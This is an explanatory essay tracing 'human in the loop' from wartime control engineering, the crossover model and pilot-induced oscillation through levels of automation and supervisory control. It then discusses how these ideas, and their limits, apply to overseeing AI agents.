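# Human-in-the-loop design: its origins in control engineering and automation, and what carries over to AI agents

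## What "human in the loop" has meant since the 1940s

An automated system has a "human in the loop" when it cannot complete its action without a person's input or consent. The term comes from control engineering, where the loop was the circuit of measurement and correction that kept a machine on course, and a human, such as a pilot or gunner, was one part of that circuit. Engineers, regulators and companies have since applied the term to doctors who read a computer's diagnosis, officers who authorise a weapon, workers who label data, and people who supervise AI agents. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans several steps, such as searching files, running code and sending email, and carries them out with software tools.

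Over time, the term also became an assurance. A company that advertises a human in the loop usually wants customers to infer that its product is safe. The engineering sense does not support that inference, because a pilot can be an indispensable part of the control loop and still crash the aircraft.

### The loop and the places a person can take

In a feedback loop, the result of an action comes back as information that shapes the next action. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a technician regulating the temperature of an industrial oven. Say the oven should be at 200 degrees and the thermometer reads 180. The technician compares the two numbers, opens the gas valve a little, waits, and looks again. If the thermometer now reads 210, she closes the valve partway. The difference between the desired and measured temperatures is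 the error, and each pass through the loop shrinks it, provided that her corrections are neither too large nor too late. If she had no thermometer and left the valve at a fixed setting, she would be running the oven "open loop", because its actual temperature would not affect the valve setting.

Here the technician is an operator, a person who controls a machine directly. If she walks away, the temperature drifts. Once a thermostat is installed, it compares the measured temperature with the target and adjusts the valve many times an hour. The technician chooses the target, checks the dial and switches to manual when something looks wrong. She has become a supervisor, a person who sets goals for an automated system, watches it and intervenes. The thermostat's fast loop runs without her, inside a slower loop that goes from the dial through her to the settings.

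Writers distinguish these positions by preposition, though their usage varies. A human is in the loop if the system cannot finish its action without her. This covers both the technician at the valve and a technician whose thermostat needs her approval before each change. A human is on the loop if the system acts by itself while she watches and can intervene. "Over the loop" is a looser term for someone who sets the rules and limits and reviews results in bulk, like a plant engineer who reads the monthly records of forty ovens. A human is out of the loop if the system acts and nobody can change what it does.

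The two technicians who count as "in the loop" differ in how soon their inattention becomes noticeable. If the one at the valve stops paying attention, the oven's temperature soon drifts. The one who grants permission can keep pressing "yes" without paying attention, and the oven will work normally until the thermostat is wrong.

### Gunners, pilots and the first models

The study of people as parts of machines developed around weapons. Roscoe's *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (1997), a history based largely on his own recollections and correspondence, begins in 1939, when psychologists at Cambridge under Frederick Bartlett took up design problems in aircraft and armoured vehicles. Kenneth Craik, Margaret Vince and W. E. Hick studied how the design of a system affects manual control, including which way a display should move when the operator moves the control. In the United States,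 a project on the army's anti-aircraft artillery began at Tufts College in 1942 and led to a simulator for tracking targets with a gun director, the device that works out where to aim. A gunner following an aircraft closes a feedback loop by watching the gap between sight and target and moving the controls to shrink it while the target keeps moving.

Some wartime problems could be solved without a theory of loops. In 1943 the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis looked into why crews of several American aircraft, including the B-17, kept retracting the wheels instead of the flaps after landing. Accident reports had blamed the pilots, but Chapanis recognised that the cockpit design was at fault. The two controls were nearly identical and sat side by side. On the C-47 they were apart and worked differently, and its copilots never made the mistake. The fix was to put a small rubber-tyred wheel on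 the end of one control and a wedge on the end of the other. Roscoe writes that crews of the modified planes then stopped retracting their wheels after landing.

Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, placed this kind of work in the first of three phases. Thomas Sheridan was an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his essay dates from the mid-1980s; 2020 is the year of its republication. He warned that putting names and dates on intellectual developments is "always precarious", and his phases overlap:

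- From 1940 to 1955, researchers studied the physical interface: whether operators could read the displays, reach the controls and fit into the seat. People in the trade sometimes called it "knobs and dials engineering".
- From 1955 to 1970, they borrowed mathematical models from engineering to describe the person and the machine as one closed system.
- From 1970 to 1985, they turned to computers, both as aids to an operator's decisions and as a way of thinking about thought.

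The second phase had wartime roots. Tustin in Britain in 1944, and James, Nichols and Phillips in the United States in 1947, published the first works that modelled the human operators of tanks and aircraft with the same kinds of equations engineers used for machines. In 1948 the mathematician Norbert Wiener named the wider idea cybernetics, from the Greek for "steersman", and defined it as communication and control "in the animal and the machine". If one theory covered both, an engineer could draw a person as one more box in a circuit diagram. According to Sheridan, the best models of human operators eventually predicted their responses with 95% accuracy on narrow, well-defined tasks.

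Researchers differed on what the human in the loop should do. Birmingham and Taylor (1954), in *A Design Philosophy for Man-Machine Control Systems*, observed that people respond more precisely when their task is simpler, at least for short periods. They concluded that designers should arrange the machinery so that the human "need act only as a simple amplifier". McRuer and Krendel (1962), in *The Man-Machine System Concept*, instead stressed the person's capacity to adapt, which they thought made for an unusual control system. Birmingham and Taylor wanted to remove everything complicated from the person's task, but adaptability is of little use when the task never changes.

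### Partnership and advice

All of this concerned steering. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a partnership in thinking in his paper "Man-Computer Symbiosis". In passages quoted by Ko (2017) in *Cybernetics and Later, the History of the Integration and Simulation*, Licklider expected the contributions of operators and equipment to "blend together so completely" in many operations that analysts would struggle to separate them. He imagined a decision for which the person and the computer both came up with relevant precedents, and the computer then suggested a course of action that agreed with the person's intuition. They would need a shared display on which each could draw graphs and write notes and equations to the other.

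Ko contrasts the proposal with the wishes of American commanders at the time, who wanted computers gradually to take over the judgment itself. Air Force intelligence hoped that a giant mainframe would detect Soviet military moves from patterns in behaviour. Licklider mocked the idea of a machine playing Sherlock Holmes with reports of who had drunk two Martinis. In 1962 he became head of an office at the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, which went on to fund interactive computing at about $14 million a year. Yet in May 1963 the agency's own director, Jack Ruina, told Congress that however complex the hardware, "except for NIKE–ZEUS, a man is always there", because a missile defence system would have to fire with no human intervention.

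Ko calls this policy self-contradictory, but it seems less so given the time available. A person working through a problem with a computer has minutes or days, while the crew of an anti-missile battery would have had almost no time. Ruina's remark also shows that, by 1963, an official could assume that a weapon system would normally include a person and that leaving one out needed explaining.

Licklider's partnership reached ordinary work through decision aids, particularly expert systems, which are programs that answer questions and give advice from a store of specialist knowledge. Sheridan put these in his third phase. He wrote that the control models had worked for flying but were "relatively helpless" with tasks such as medical diagnosis or managing investments, where expert systems were beginning to prove useful.

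A thermostat controls a valve and receives feedback as a temperature reading, but an expert system gives advice to a doctor, who decides and acts. The program may never receive information about what happened to the patient. A program also needs some scale of better and worse to recommend one option over another, and Sheridan thought that scale had to come from people. He suggested that as computers took over more of the planning, the last human role might be "deciding on value".

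Control of machines with sensors and motors developed separately. Sheridan described a progression from hands-on control to one person in charge of several remote robots, and he called the later stages supervisory control. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) quotes his definition, in which the computer runs the control loop by itself, while people give it new instructions from time to time and get a steady flow of information back. So by the mid-1980s a person could steer an automated system, take its advice or supervise it, and writers later used "in the loop" for all three roles.

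### The phrase in print

The phrase "man in the loop" is harder to trace than the idea, but it was in print by July 1967, when NASA published *Man in the Loop* (Smith, 1967), part of the sixteen-volume series *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*. The "loop" is a control circuit that includes the pilot. Smith wrote that in early aircraft the response of the system "was unstable without man in the loop", meaning that the aircraft would not hold its course without the pilot.

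That is only the latest possible date for the phrase's origin. Merriam-Webster's *episode 45 first known use* points out that people have nearly always used a word in speech for years before anyone prints it. Smith's title appears in the series list beside "Nonlinear Systems" and "Rendezvous and Docking" with no sign that it needed explaining, so his readers probably knew the expression already. A few years earlier, though, writers could still disagree about whether a person belonged to the loop. Popular Electronics' *What Is a Servomechanism* (1959) classed a control circuit with a human operator as "open loop", which is correct only if the operator's eyes and hands don't count as part of the circuit. Nobody has a good claim to have coined the phrase, and any exact year given for its origin is doubtful.

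The origin of the everyday expression "out of the loop", meaning uninformed, is even less certain. The forum thread *Electronic origins for "loop"* reproduces a newspaper-style column from 2000 that dates the expression to around 1983 and suggests it may have come from computing. Political Dictionary's *out of the loop* lists rival derivations from aircraft controls, military command and electrical circuits. The everyday meaning is different because a person in this loop receives information but isn't expected to control anything.

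Smith's volume also records a change in the pilot's job. Autopilots had taken over stabilisation, and he described the pilot's main role as having moved from "stabilizing element" to systems manager. He thought that deciding how much the pilot should still do was among the hardest problems in designing any crewed vehicle, and engineers had not always decided it scientifically. Often a pilot was aboard for some other reason and was put in command by convention. A pilot in command had to be able to interrupt the automatic controls, and so had to be following them closely already. Smith therefore reasoned that designers might as well make the pilot an essential part of the loop, even where automatic equipment could have done the work efficiently.

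### From description to rule

Smith also used the phrase for a test method. An engineer could have a computer calculate a vehicle's motion while a trained pilot sat at the controls of a mock cockpit. This became known as human-in-the-loop simulation, in which the person is real and the rest may be a model. Researchers were already applying similar methods to organisations. Geisler (1959), in *The Use of Man-Machine Simulation in the Design of Control Systems*, recommended them for designing the systems the Air Force would use to plan and direct its resources. In this sense, "in the loop" describes the experimental set-up and does not indicate how the finished system will work.

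In discussions of weapons, the phrase came to distinguish degrees of human control. A US Air Force planning document of May 2009, quoted in the blog post *Human In The Loop Required. Or was that On the Loop?*, predicted that humans would increasingly be "on the loop", "monitoring the execution of certain decisions". Three years later the campaign group Human Rights Watch published a classification by Bonnie Docherty, which LIMSWiki's *Human in the loop* reproduces. With a human in the loop, a person must instigate the weapon's action; on the loop, a person may abort it; out of the loop, no human action is involved. Docherty's categories depend on who starts the attack and who can stop it, whereas Smith had asked whether the vehicle would be stable without the pilot.

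At about the same time, some engineers turned the description into a design rule. *Human in the loop (glossary)* (2024), an entry in the systems-engineering reference work SEBoK, is taken from a 2013 paper by Jackson and Ferris. They made the phrase a principle of resilience: a system should always include a human when there is "a need for human cognition".

Machine learning gave the phrase another meaning. *Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning* (Wang, Guo and Chen, 2022) reviewed ways of bringing people into every step of a learning system's life cycle. The simplest is labelling, in which workers attach the right answers to the examples a program will learn from. *Society-in-the-Loop* adds the example of a person who helps improve a spam filter by marking an email as spam, and calls the filter an active learning system. Strictly, in active learning the program selects the examples whose labels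 would improve it most and has a person label them, which reduces the number of labels needed.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind today's chatbots, belongs to the same family. People rate or compare a model's answers, and a training procedure adjusts the model to produce more of what they preferred. *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes this as a control loop in which the model is the system under control, the human feedback is the signal, and the learning algorithm is the controller. If that is right, the human rater now fills the role of the thermometer, and the algorithm fills that of the technician. The loop is real, but it acts on the model's future behaviour and does not let the rater stop a particular answer or action.

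*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) distinguishes three lineages of the term, and all three meet in the AI agent. The person must prevent unintended harm, as in aviation, and authorise consequential actions, as with autonomous weapons, while developers can use what the person does to train the model further, as in machine learning. Suppose a coding agent is about to delete a folder and shows an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse an action before the agent carries it out. Clicking "allow" may then be a safety check, a grant of permission and a training example at once. The person clicking usually has their own work to finish too because, as Mitchell and colleagues observe, an agent's overseer is often also its user.

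The terms "in," "on" and "over the loop" apply fairly easily to AI agents. An agent that needs approval before every command has a human in the loop. If the agent works through a task while its user watches a log and can stop it, the human is on the loop. A manager who decides which folders the company's agents may touch, and reads a sample of their logs each month, is over the loop.

### The promise of safety

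In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) criticize the growing use of "human in the loop" to imply that an AI decision system is safe. They compare the practice to greenwashing, the use of flattering environmental language to sell a product. Loose definitions make this easy. One that they quote requires only human input "at some level". The textbook glossary entry *human in the loop* requires a human who "makes or strongly influences the final decision", but doesn't define how strong the influence must be. Wilson and colleagues point out that claiming human involvement can also bring a legal benefit, because some European data-protection rights apply only to decisions that rest "solely on automated processing".

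Their central argument is that the metaphor "human in the loop" lets readers assume a person can control a system when the company only keeps that person informed. In a control loop, information flows one way and instructions flow back to change what the machine does. When a colleague keeps you in the loop, you get information but normally aren't expected to act. They also argue that deployed decision systems contain no loop at all, because information comes in from many places, a decision comes out, and nothing routinely returns to those sources. In their view, the only true loops in the field are in training, and nobody designed those for oversight.

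This seems right for a program that scores loan applications, but it fits AI agents less well. An agent runs a command, reads the result and uses it to choose the next command, which is feedback in the same sense as the technician's thermometer and valve. The old engineering question of whether the loop passes through a person, and at what point, therefore applies to agents too. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing* treats people and AI as sharing control loops at the level of the task, and cautions against reducing the human in the loop to a "static checkpoint". But Wilson and colleagues' practical test applies to agents as much as to loan scores, so anyone who claims to have a human in the loop should be able to show what effect the human has.

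### Oversight and its three aims

Human oversight is the deliberate monitoring of an automated system, with the power to intervene, in order to reduce harm. Mitchell and colleagues define it as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, override or otherwise intervene in what a system does. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They treat oversight as an activity that an organisation must explicitly assign to someone, and they judge its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. An approval prompt that users dismiss without reading provides the mechanism, but by the stricter standard hardly any oversight is taking place.

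Arguments about oversight often fail to distinguish three aims that can all be called reducing harm. Gaube and colleagues use the example of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans while radiologists review what it flags. One aim is to catch errors, as when the tool misses a bleed and the radiologist finds it. Whether there is a bleed is a question of fact, so researchers can count how often she succeeds. Another aim is to supply judgment. Whether to operate on a very frail patient depends on what the patient would want and which risks are worth taking, and no later scan will show that the choice was correct. Sheridan expected this to be the last role left to people. The third aim is to carry responsibility, so that an identifiable person answers for the outcome.

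An arrangement can serve one of these aims and fail the others. If the tool becomes far more accurate than the radiologist, there is less reason for her to check its findings, and she may even introduce mistakes by overruling it. But someone still needs to weigh whether the frail patient should have the operation. Responsibility is the easiest of the three to arrange on paper, since it takes only a name and a signature. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control" when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do so. A radiologist with a few seconds for each scan is in that position, because she is responsible for every report she signs, including those that miss bleeds she had no time to find.

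## The person as a controller in a feedback loop

Engineers who studied people steering machines learned to estimate whether a person's corrections would shrink an error or enlarge it, based on how late the corrections arrive and how strong they are.

### An equation for an operator

In *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, McRuer and Krendel (1974) quote a British report from before the Second World War that called the mathematical study of controlled flight "almost impossible on account of the adaptability of the pilot". A pilot would follow one rule for working the controls in one aircraft and a different rule in the next. Tustin's wartime work on gunners tested whether a simple rule could still describe most of an operator's behavior. Engineers call the behavior that the rule doesn't describe the "remnant".

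The standard experiment is a tracking task. A dot on a screen drifts away from a fixed mark, and the operator moves a stick to bring it back. The operator sees only the error, which is the distance between the dot and the mark. The drift looks random, so nobody can learn it in advance. The engineer records the movements of the dot and the stick and looks for the rule that connects them.

The two most important properties of the rule are gain and delay. Gain is the strength of the response, so an operator with high gain moves the stick a long way for a small error. Delay is the time between a change in the error and the response to it. Together they largely determine whether the swings after a disturbance die away (a stable loop) or grow (an unstable one).

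McRuer and Krendel show recordings from several simulated machines. A professional instructor pilot controlled all the machines below except the one whose stick sets position, which a relatively untrained non-pilot controlled.

| What the stick does | What the operator responded to | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the machine's position | The error added up over time | 0.18 s |
| Sets its speed | The error itself | 0.14 s |
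| Sets its acceleration | How fast the error was changing | 0.43 s |
| Sets the speed of an unstable machine that runs away if left alone | The error itself | 0.07 s |

The operators changed their behaviour to suit the machine, as the British report had feared, but the changes followed a pattern. When the stick set the position, the operator smoothed the error. When it set the acceleration, so that the machine responded sluggishly and then kept going, the operator anticipated, and needed about three times as long to respond as when it set the speed. In each case the person supplied what the machine lacked, and the combination of the two stayed nearly the same. This is the crossover model:

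person × machine ≈ ω_c · e^(−jωτ) / (jω)

Here ω is how fast the error swings back and forth, in radians per second (a full swing is about 6.3 radians). The symbol j is the square root of −1, which engineers use to keep track of timing within a swing. Dividing by jω represents accumulation, since the machine's position is the sum of all the corrections so far. The term e^(−jωτ) is a delay of τ seconds. The crossover frequency, ω_c, separates slow errors, which the loop largely removes, from fast ones, which it barely reduces. The formula is most accurate near this frequency. Taken together, the terms mean that the machine moves back towards the target at a speed of ω_c times the error τ seconds ago.

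Gaines (1969), in *Linear and Nonlinear Models of the Human Controller*, warned that some of the apparent adaptation could come from fitting a linear equation to the operator's behavior. A switch that is either fully on or fully off gives the same output for a small error as for a large one. An engineer who fits a linear equation to it will find a gain that falls as errors grow, although the switch has not adapted. This effect is a good reason to distrust small changes in measured gain, but it can't explain the results for the machine whose stick sets acceleration, because an operator who responded only to the size of the error would have lost control of that machine.

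Gaines also described experiments by Hall, in which pilots' control most closely matched the linear equations in simulated aircraft that they rated good to fly. The equations fit worst for the slow, poorly damped aircraft that most need fixing, because pilots threw the stick from one extreme to the other in what Hall called "rather frantic switching".

### How a correction makes matters worse

In the crossover model, the loop is stable only while the crossover frequency ω_c multiplied by the total delay τ is less than π/2, or about 1.57. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, ω_c has to stay below about 5.2 radians per second. With a delay of 0.8 seconds, the limit falls to about 2.0.

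The limit comes from timing. Suppose the error swings from side to side in a regular cycle. The machine's position accumulates the corrections, so it runs a quarter of a cycle behind them. If the delay adds another quarter, each correction takes effect half a cycle late, when the error has changed sign, and the operator pushes the machine further in the wrong direction.

An operator with an ω_c of 4 responds to an error of one degree by moving the machine back at four degrees per second. Suppose a gust suddenly pushes the machine one degree off target. With a 0.3-second delay, the correction starts 0.3 seconds after the gust and brings the machine back to the target in a quarter of a second. But the operator is still responding to the old error, so the machine overshoots by 0.7 degrees. The later swings get smaller, and the machine settles. With a 0.8-second delay, the same operator following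 the same rule overshoots by 2.7 degrees, then corrects even more strongly, and the swings keep growing.

The operator can restore stability by correcting more gently, but this reduces accuracy. For targets that move slowly compared with ω_c, McRuer and Krendel derive a "1/3 law", in which the average squared error, as a share of the target's average squared movement, is about ⅓(ω_i/ω_c)², where ω_i is the highest frequency in the target's movement. Halving ω_c therefore doubles the typical error. To avoid overshoot altogether, the operator must correct even more gently, keeping the product of ω_c and τ below about 0.37. This limits ω_c to about 1.2 at a delay of 0.3 seconds and to less than 0.5 at 0.8 seconds.

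People seem to leave themselves a small margin. In experiments that McRuer and Krendel report, operators had an ω_c of 4.75 and a delay of 0.18 seconds when the stick set speed, and an ω_c of 3.25 and a delay of 0.33 seconds when it set acceleration. In both cases, another 0.15 seconds of delay would have brought the loop to its stability limit if the operator had kept correcting as strongly.

### Pilot-induced oscillation

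Aircraft that would ordinarily fly steadily if left alone sometimes swing up and down or from side to side because the pilot is trying to hold them steady. Engineers call this pilot-induced oscillation. The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) objected to the name because it implies that the pilot is at fault, whereas most severe cases result from flaws in the aircraft's design, especially its flight controls. Investigators can often work out afterwards what the pilot should have done, but pilots typically can't work this out and do it in time.

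In one of the best-documented cases, in January 1960, the automatic stabiliser of a T-38 training jet set up a small, rapid oscillation while the pilot was applying no force to the stick. The pilot switched the stabiliser off and took over. Within about one cycle the aircraft was swinging between plus and minus 5 g, and the swings grew to 8 g, close to the airframe's limit. They stopped when the pilot stopped trying to control them. Putting a person back in the loop had made a small oscillation dangerous, partly because of delay and partly because of the mechanics of the control system.

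Delay played a clearer part in the Space Shuttle's fifth free-flight landing test, in October 1977. *Simulator Study of the Effect of Control-System Time Delays on the Occurrence* (Riley and Miller, 1980) reports that the Shuttle approached high and fast as the pilot aimed for a particular spot on a concrete runway. It began to pitch up and down. The control surfaces were moving as fast as they could, and the software gave pitch commands priority. When one wheel touched first and the Shuttle rolled, the pilot's roll commands had no effect for nearly 0.8 seconds, and a second oscillation began. Both oscillations stopped when the pilot let go of the hand controller.

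*Analysis of a longitudinal pilot-induced oscillation experienced on the approach and landing* puts the frequency of the Shuttle pilot's pitch inputs at 3 to 3.5 radians per second. In the crossover model, a steady oscillation at that frequency implies a total delay of about half a second. *Space Shuttle Pilot-Induced-Oscillation Research Testing* (Powers, 1984) attributes roughly 0.2 seconds of delay to the Shuttle's controls. The pilot's response and the speed limit on the control surfaces could plausibly account for the rest.

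Riley and Miller tested the effect of delay by removing almost all of it from a simulated Shuttle and adding it back in steps while two astronauts, two research pilots and an engineer tracked a target aircraft. Oscillations appeared when the added delay was close to the real Shuttle's, became more frequent with more delay and disappeared with less.

The same delay can be harmless in an easier task. Powers describes flights where pilots landed an F-8 jet with added delay, either anywhere on a very long runway or at a marked point after a late sideways manoeuvre. With a delay of about 0.2 seconds, the difficulty of the landing significantly affected how well they thought the aircraft handled. NASA modified the Shuttle's controls, but it also made the pilot's task easier by relating touchdown to the Shuttle's speed instead of a fixed point on the runway. In the model's terms, pilots could then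 manage with a lower ω_c.

A sudden demand for precision has the opposite effect. The National Research Council's *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (1997) describes a refuelling test of an F-14 fighter whose backup controls could move its tail surfaces only slowly. The pilot approached the tanker in stages, and the aircraft handled well to within about five feet of the refuelling basket. On contact it swung so violently that it ended up above the tanker's tail, banked at 90 degrees. Instruments on a later flight showed that the pilot's inputs tripled in the last seconds, when the pilot stopped following the tanker to within feet and began aiming at the basket to within inches. The larger inputs also increased the delay, because slow control surfaces fall further behind larger commands, and neither change had appeared earlier in the approach.

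A feedback loop can also become unstable without a long delay. In 1992, a YF-22 fighter hit the runway after the pilot raised the landing gear and the control software switched to a setting that made the aircraft much more sensitive to the stick. This raised the gain of the whole loop even though the pilot's habits had not changed, and the control surfaces again could not keep up.

These episodes resemble the tracking task more than ordinary flying does. Pilots normally look ahead and make practised movements, and Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2017) complain in *Manual Control Cybernetics* that existing theory can model "only the exception in manual control, and not the rule". But they also list stress among the reasons an operator may go back to reacting to the error alone. If stress does have this effect, the model should be most useful in emergencies.

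### Moving, waiting and looking

When the delay is several seconds long, continuous steering becomes almost useless. In the early 1960s William Ferrell, who worked with Sheridan, studied this problem with a remote manipulator, a mechanical hand that a person operates from a distance. One prospective use was work on the Moon, where a radio signal from Earth takes about 2.6 seconds to travel there and back. Ferrell delayed the hand's visible response to the operator's movement by up to about three seconds. In the crossover model, a three-second delay limits ω_c to only about 0.5.

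Ferrell's operators avoided the instability by giving up continuous control. They made a movement, waited for the hand to catch up, and checked where it was before making the next one. They could still work accurately this way, but slowly. The number of movements depended on the precision the task required, not on the delay, so the added time was roughly the number of movements multiplied by the sum of the delay and the operator's reaction time. With a three-second delay, a task that takes eight movements would need at least 24 extra seconds. Practice could reduce the number of movements, but not the wait after each one.

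In 1967 Ferrell and Sheridan proposed supervisory control as a way around this. The operator would send a goal, such as moving the hand until it touched a block and then gripping it. A computer beside the hand would read the touch sensors and make the small corrections with no transmission delay. If one instruction replaced all eight movements, the operator would wait three seconds for the signal instead of 24. The computer was given the fast loop because it was near enough to the hand to make corrections in time, which would be a good reason even if the person had better judgment. But a badly chosen goal can move the hand a long way before anyone sees the result, so the computer also needs a rule for when to stop.

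### What carries over to AI agents

An approval prompt before every command puts the supervisor of an AI agent in the position of Ferrell's operators. The agent makes one move, then waits while the person checks it. Errors cannot accumulate during the wait, but the total waiting time grows with the number of steps. A coding agent that runs its own tests and fixes failures before reporting back is closer to supervisory control, because it closes the fast loop itself and involves the person once per task.

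If the agent does not wait for its supervisor, the number of actions it takes before a correction reaches it is its rate of action multiplied by the total delay. An agent that acts every two seconds will take 30 more actions if its supervisor needs a minute to notice a problem, understand it and intervene. A prominent stop button shortens only the time needed to intervene. If the total delay is still too long, the protection has to be automatic.

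Late corrections can also go wrong much as they do in an aircraft. Suppose a user sees in the log that an agent has changed the wrong settings file and types "undo your last change". By the time the agent reads the message, its last change may be a correct edit to another file, so it undoes that edit and leaves the mistake in place. Pausing the agent first, or naming the exact change to reverse, avoids this because the correction no longer depends on what the agent has done since the mistake.

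The equations do not carry over. They apply to tasks in which the operator can always see the error as a distance and reduce it with a small push in the other direction. An agent works in separate steps of very unequal importance, and often nobody can say how far it is from its goal. It has no ω_c, so a supervisor cannot use the limit of 1.57 to work out how many seconds are available. Even the product of rate and delay measures only the number of actions, not the harm they do. Reading 30 files by mistake may not matter, but deleting one database does.

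The pilot's remedy of letting go is also less dependable with an AI agent. It worked for the Shuttle and the T-38 because both tended to settle without the pilot's input. An agent pursuing the wrong goal will keep pursuing it if its supervisor stops intervening.

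## From steering to supervising: levels of automation and kinds of oversight

Ferrell and Sheridan assigned the fast control loop to the computer because the operator was too far away to respond in time. Most jobs have no such transmission delay, so designers need another way to decide which parts of the work the machine should do.

### Fitts's list

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors, Chapanis among them, published a report on improving air navigation and traffic control. Researchers remember it for eleven statements comparing people with the machines of the day:

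- People were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from cases to general rules, and exercising judgment.
- Machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and calculating, and doing many things at once.

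The obvious way to use the list is to give each task to whichever side does it better. Kitchen Soap (2013), a blog about running large websites, calls this the "compensatory" principle. Under the cruder "left-over" principle, designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. The blog quotes the engineering psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, writing with Sheridan, who object that automating each subsystem because it makes economic sense for that subsystem doesn't usually produce the best overall system. If a machine takes over nine steps of a ten-step job, the person may do the tenth badly because they don't know what happened in the other nine. Fitts and his co-authors had anticipated some of this, and urged great caution in assuming that people could monitor a complex machine and take over when it broke down.

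The Fitts list gives people the advantage in storing information, which nobody would do now. But de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, argue that the list has lasted because it works as a scientific theory. It is simple and plausible, and it applies to almost any job. A designer can update the entries and keep the principle.

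### The supervisor's five tasks

Sheridan divided the work by listing what is left for a person to do once a computer closes the fast loop. The supervisor plans, teaches the computer, monitors it, intervenes, and learns from the result. In a version published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, Sheridan called the teaching "programming the computer".

A mechanical arm from Sheridan's laboratory illustrates the tasks. In the late 1970s T. L. Brooks, while working on a thesis there, built a system that let an operator teach the arm to take a nut off a bolt. The operator first planned the job, including how hard the arm should pull, then taught the arm by moving it to the nut, recording the position and pressing buttons to enter a short program. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the resistance was above a set level, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm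 let go, went back and tried again. Otherwise the program ended.

While the arm worked, the operator monitored it and could intervene by pressing a stop button or pulling on the control stick. Taking over was awkward because by then the stick and the arm were often in different positions. Afterwards, an operator who had learned that the arm pulled too weakly could change the setting, save the program and use it on the next nut.

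Most of the thinking in this example happens before the arm moves. A design that provides only a screen and a stop button helps the supervisor monitor and intervene, but not with the other three tasks.

### Ten levels

The best-known scale of automation also came from work on underwater remote control. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) sets out ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision and the action that follows. The table paraphrases them and adds an example in which an AI coding agent might delete a folder.

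| Level | Division of work | The agent and the folder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job, up to handing it to the computer to carry out | The user chooses the folder and types the command |
| 2 | The computer helps by finding the options | The agent lists folders that could go |
| 3 | The computer finds the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow | The agent lists them and recommends one |
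| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out | The agent writes a single command for the user to run or ignore |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | The agent shows an approval prompt |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it | The agent announces that it will delete the folder in ten minutes |
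| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did | The agent deletes the folder and reports it |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked | The agent deletes the folder and keeps a record |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person if it decides to | The agent reports the deletion if it rates it important |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the person | The agent decides unprompted that the folder should go, and may never mention it |

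Many writers cite a later version, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. In that version, the computer offers no help at level 1, and at level 6 it allows the person only "a restricted time" to veto the action. The change to level 6 matters because a person with two seconds to veto an action has no real chance to do so.

The most important boundary is between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the computer acts only if a person approves, which Charles Billings, who studied cockpit automation at NASA, called management by consent. At level 6 it acts unless she vetoes the action, which is management by exception. Management by consent puts the person in the loop, while management by exception puts her on the loop. Level 7 also counts as management by exception if she can stop the next action or undo the last one.

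If the supervisor leaves the room, an agent under management by consent waits at its next prompt for approval, while one under management by exception carries on. But judging 200 actions at ten seconds each would take her over half an hour, and people who approve actions that often tend to miss the bad ones. Consent therefore suits actions that are rare and hard to reverse, while exception suits frequent actions that she can easily undo.

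### Four stages

A system can be highly automated in some tasks and not at all in others, which a single number for its level of automation doesn't show. For example, a car's navigation system finds the car's position, works out where the traffic is and picks a route, but the driver still steers.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens dealt with this in their 2000 paper by dividing a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. The navigation system rates high on the first two stages but only fairly high on the third, because the driver can ignore the route, and it doesn't act at all. They advised designers to pick a level for each stage and then consider how it would affect the person's workload, situation awareness (knowing what is happening, what it means and what comes next), skill and readiness to check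 the machine. Designers should also consider how reliable the automation was and how serious its mistakes would be. Where mistakes were dangerous, they were warier of automating the choice of action than the gathering of information.

An experiment from the year before suggests that it matters which stage is automated. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), thirty people worked on a simulated control task while the researchers varied who monitored the displays, generated options, chose one and carried it out. As long as everything worked, automating the last step improved performance most. Having the person and the computer generate options together produced worse results than leaving that step to either alone. Working jointly takes effort, and an intermediate level of automation isn't necessarily a good compromise.

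The division of work between person and machine can also change during a task, which is called adaptive automation. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013) trace its development in *Human-automation interaction research*. One approach estimates the operator's state, for example from physiological signals, so that the machine can take on more work when the person is overloaded.

### The objection to levels

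In 2002 Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who studied accidents and people's work with complex systems, criticized the assumption behind both Fitts's list and the levels that a machine can take over part of a job and leave the rest unchanged. They called this the substitution myth and argued that automation changes the job. A pilot with an autopilot steers less, but has to program the autopilot, remember which mode it is in and work out why it has just done something unexpected. None of these tasks existed before, so no division of the old job would have included them. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how people and machines could work well together, and thought the levels gave them little help with that.

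Defenders of levels can reply that they never denied that automation changes human work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens wrote in 2000 that it does so in ways designers often don't intend or anticipate, and so they advised examining workload and skill at each level. On this reading, a level describes a design decision, and experiments are needed to find out how that decision affects the person.

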